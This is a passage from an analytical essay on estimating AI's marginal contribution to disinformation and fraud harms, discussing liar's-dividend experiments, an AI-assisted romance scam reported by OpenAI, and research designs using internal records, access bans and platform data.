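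Written evidence is easier to dismiss than video, but the experiments by Schiff and colleagues do not show that language models have made this worse. They ran the experiments in 2021 and 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and politicians could benefit from calling a report fake without mentioning a language model. Calling a report fake was at least as effective as denying it, but some of the benefit may come from any denial. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could randomly assign people to read a plain denial, a claim that a person had forged the evidence, or a claim that a machine had written it.

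A smaller German study suggests that video may no longer offer much protection against false claims that real evidence is fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American politicians who seemed drunk during a speech. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the politicians' leadership 4.4 and 4.1 after a false claim that the clip was a deepfake, and about 3.0 for both after an apology.

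However, apologising means admitting the offence, so the gap partly reflects the damage done by confessing. The researchers estimated that believing the video to be fake accounted for only 0.20 of the average difference of 1.22 points. A third group that saw no response from the politician would have shown how much the lie itself helped.

Distrust can also lead people to better information. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to give 17,199 of its readers a quiz. A random half tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the rest tried to say where real pictures had been taken. Only 28% of answers to the AI quiz were correct. Taking it made readers much more concerned about misinformation and slightly reduced their trust in social networks and news outlets,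 including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.05 standard deviations.

But the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper then rose by about 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, and after five months these readers were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain that a source can become more valuable even as people trust it less, if they lose trust in the alternatives faster. Most of the participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper, though, and someone without a source like that might stop following the news. A fall in trust should therefore not automatically count as harm, and researchers also need to find out what people read instead.

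Warnings about disinformation can also do harm. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports a May 2022 survey of 1,790 Americans. One group first read an alarmist article about disinformation, another read a balanced article that also covered evidence of its limited reach, and a control group read nothing. The control group already rated the problem 5.6 out of 7 on average. The alarmist article raised the rating by 0.17 points, while the balanced one lowered it by 0.81.

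The alarmist article also increased support for restricting online speech and reduced satisfaction with American democracy, each by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small and only just statistically significant. The article had no detectable effect on people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system. The balanced article had none of these side effects.

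Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of warnings to build up as people see more of them, but they tested only one article, on disinformation in general. If warnings about AI work the same way, some of the damage that people attribute to language models may come from exaggerated reports about them. A study that measures only whether trust falls as AI spreads could not separate the effect of the models from the effect of the reports.

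### Fraud, where the losses are countable

Fraud avoids one of these difficulties because victims and banks can measure the loss in money. Individuals in Britain lose almost £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, according to an estimate cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. The total is uncertain because some victims never report the fraud, but there is no comparable figure for political deception.

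Even so, the amount lost because of AI is unknown. "Date Bait", a scam that OpenAI described in February 2026, shows why. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, "Klub Romantis". They aimed these at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, human scammers used ChatGPT to help press them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill".

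The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Individual sums also need checking, because OpenAI converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200 at recent exchange rates.

If the scam really did take $5,000 a day, AI's marginal effect was not necessarily the full amount, even though the scammers used AI at nearly every stage. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. Without a model, the scammers might have hired Indonesian writers and human receptionists and taken $4,000, in which case AI added $1,000. Or they might have been unable to run the scam at all, since they used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors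 and Indonesian-speaking staff.

The scammers may have had the data to measure the chatbot's effect themselves. They tracked their departments' performance and had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned and the estimated final payment. If the men had been randomly assigned to the chatbot or a human receptionist, the difference in average payment between the two groups would show how much the chatbot added at that stage.

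### Studies that could isolate AI's contribution

An operation's internal records are one way to estimate the marginal effect of a language model. If police seized the operation's computers, or an employee leaked its files, researchers could read its prompts and compare its budgets, working hours and drafts from before and after it adopted the model. This would show how much time and money the model saved, and whether the operators used the savings to publish more or to employ fewer people. A scam's files might also include records of victims' payments, which would link the use of AI directly to a loss.

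An influence operation's files rarely show how much harm it did. They may record views and likes, but not what readers believed. Staff also exaggerate their successes to their superiors, so researchers would have to check the claims against published posts. The main obstacle is getting the files, because police may hold them as evidence for years and many countries where operators work will not investigate the operators.

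Researchers can also compare groups that gain access to a model at different times. Suppose false articles rise from 100 to 130 a week in countries where a model has just become available, and from 100 to 120 in similar countries still without it. The estimated effect is 10 articles a week, because the other 20 would probably have appeared anyway. Temporary bans allow a similar comparison. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened, so researchers could compare Italian content before, during and after the block with content from similar countries.

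Comparing groups with and without access to a model would estimate how access affects the amount of false text, and perhaps how many people see it. This works best for ordinary users and small content farms, since professional operators can get around a national block with VPNs, as the Russian and Iranian users of American chatbots did. Professional operators also often write for audiences abroad, so a ban in one country may affect false text in another. Open-weight models are a more basic problem because they become available everywhere at once, leaving no group without access for comparison.

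A social media platform could measure effects on readers more directly. After discovering an influence operation, it could hide the posts from a random half of its users for a few days before removing them for everyone. Its ranking system could record which users in that half would otherwise have seen the posts. Researchers would then survey only those users and the users in the other half who did see the posts. In the worked example, this reduces the number of people needed per group from 44 million to about 17,000. If 2% of users would see the posts, each half would need about 870,000 users to supply that many, and more if some declined to answer.

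The experiment would require the platform to knowingly let people see deceptive posts that it could have removed, which would be indefensible for false voting instructions and hard to justify even for milder propaganda. People who saw the posts might also discuss them with friends whose feeds had hidden them, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The experiment would measure the effect of the whole campaign, so researchers would also need comparable human-written posts from the same accounts to isolate AI's contribution.

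Researchers outside the platforms usually can't run such experiments, but in the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to elections. Such data could measure exposure much better than public view counts do, by showing how many people saw an operation's posts, how often they saw them, and whether the platform's own recommendations spread them.

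Exposure data alone would not reveal the effect, because people who see a false post differ from those who do not. Someone who follows ten conspiracy accounts, for example, probably had unusual views before seeing another false post. The law gives researchers access to data but does not let them require a platform to run an experiment, and platforms can object to requests that would endanger security or trade secrets. Even public data can be hard to get. Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample, and only one supplied it. Britain has no equivalent system in operation. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, who think their own audience figures are almost certainly too low, want the government to set one up, with faster access during elections.

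Platform data also does not identify which posts a model wrote. AI companies can match some posts to their customers' prompts, and platforms have records of who saw them, so a study would need to combine the two. Researchers could then compare the reach of machine-written and other posts from the same account, which would avoid some of the problems with OpenAI's six Rybar tweets. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make sharing these records difficult, and the combined data would still miss text from open-weight models.
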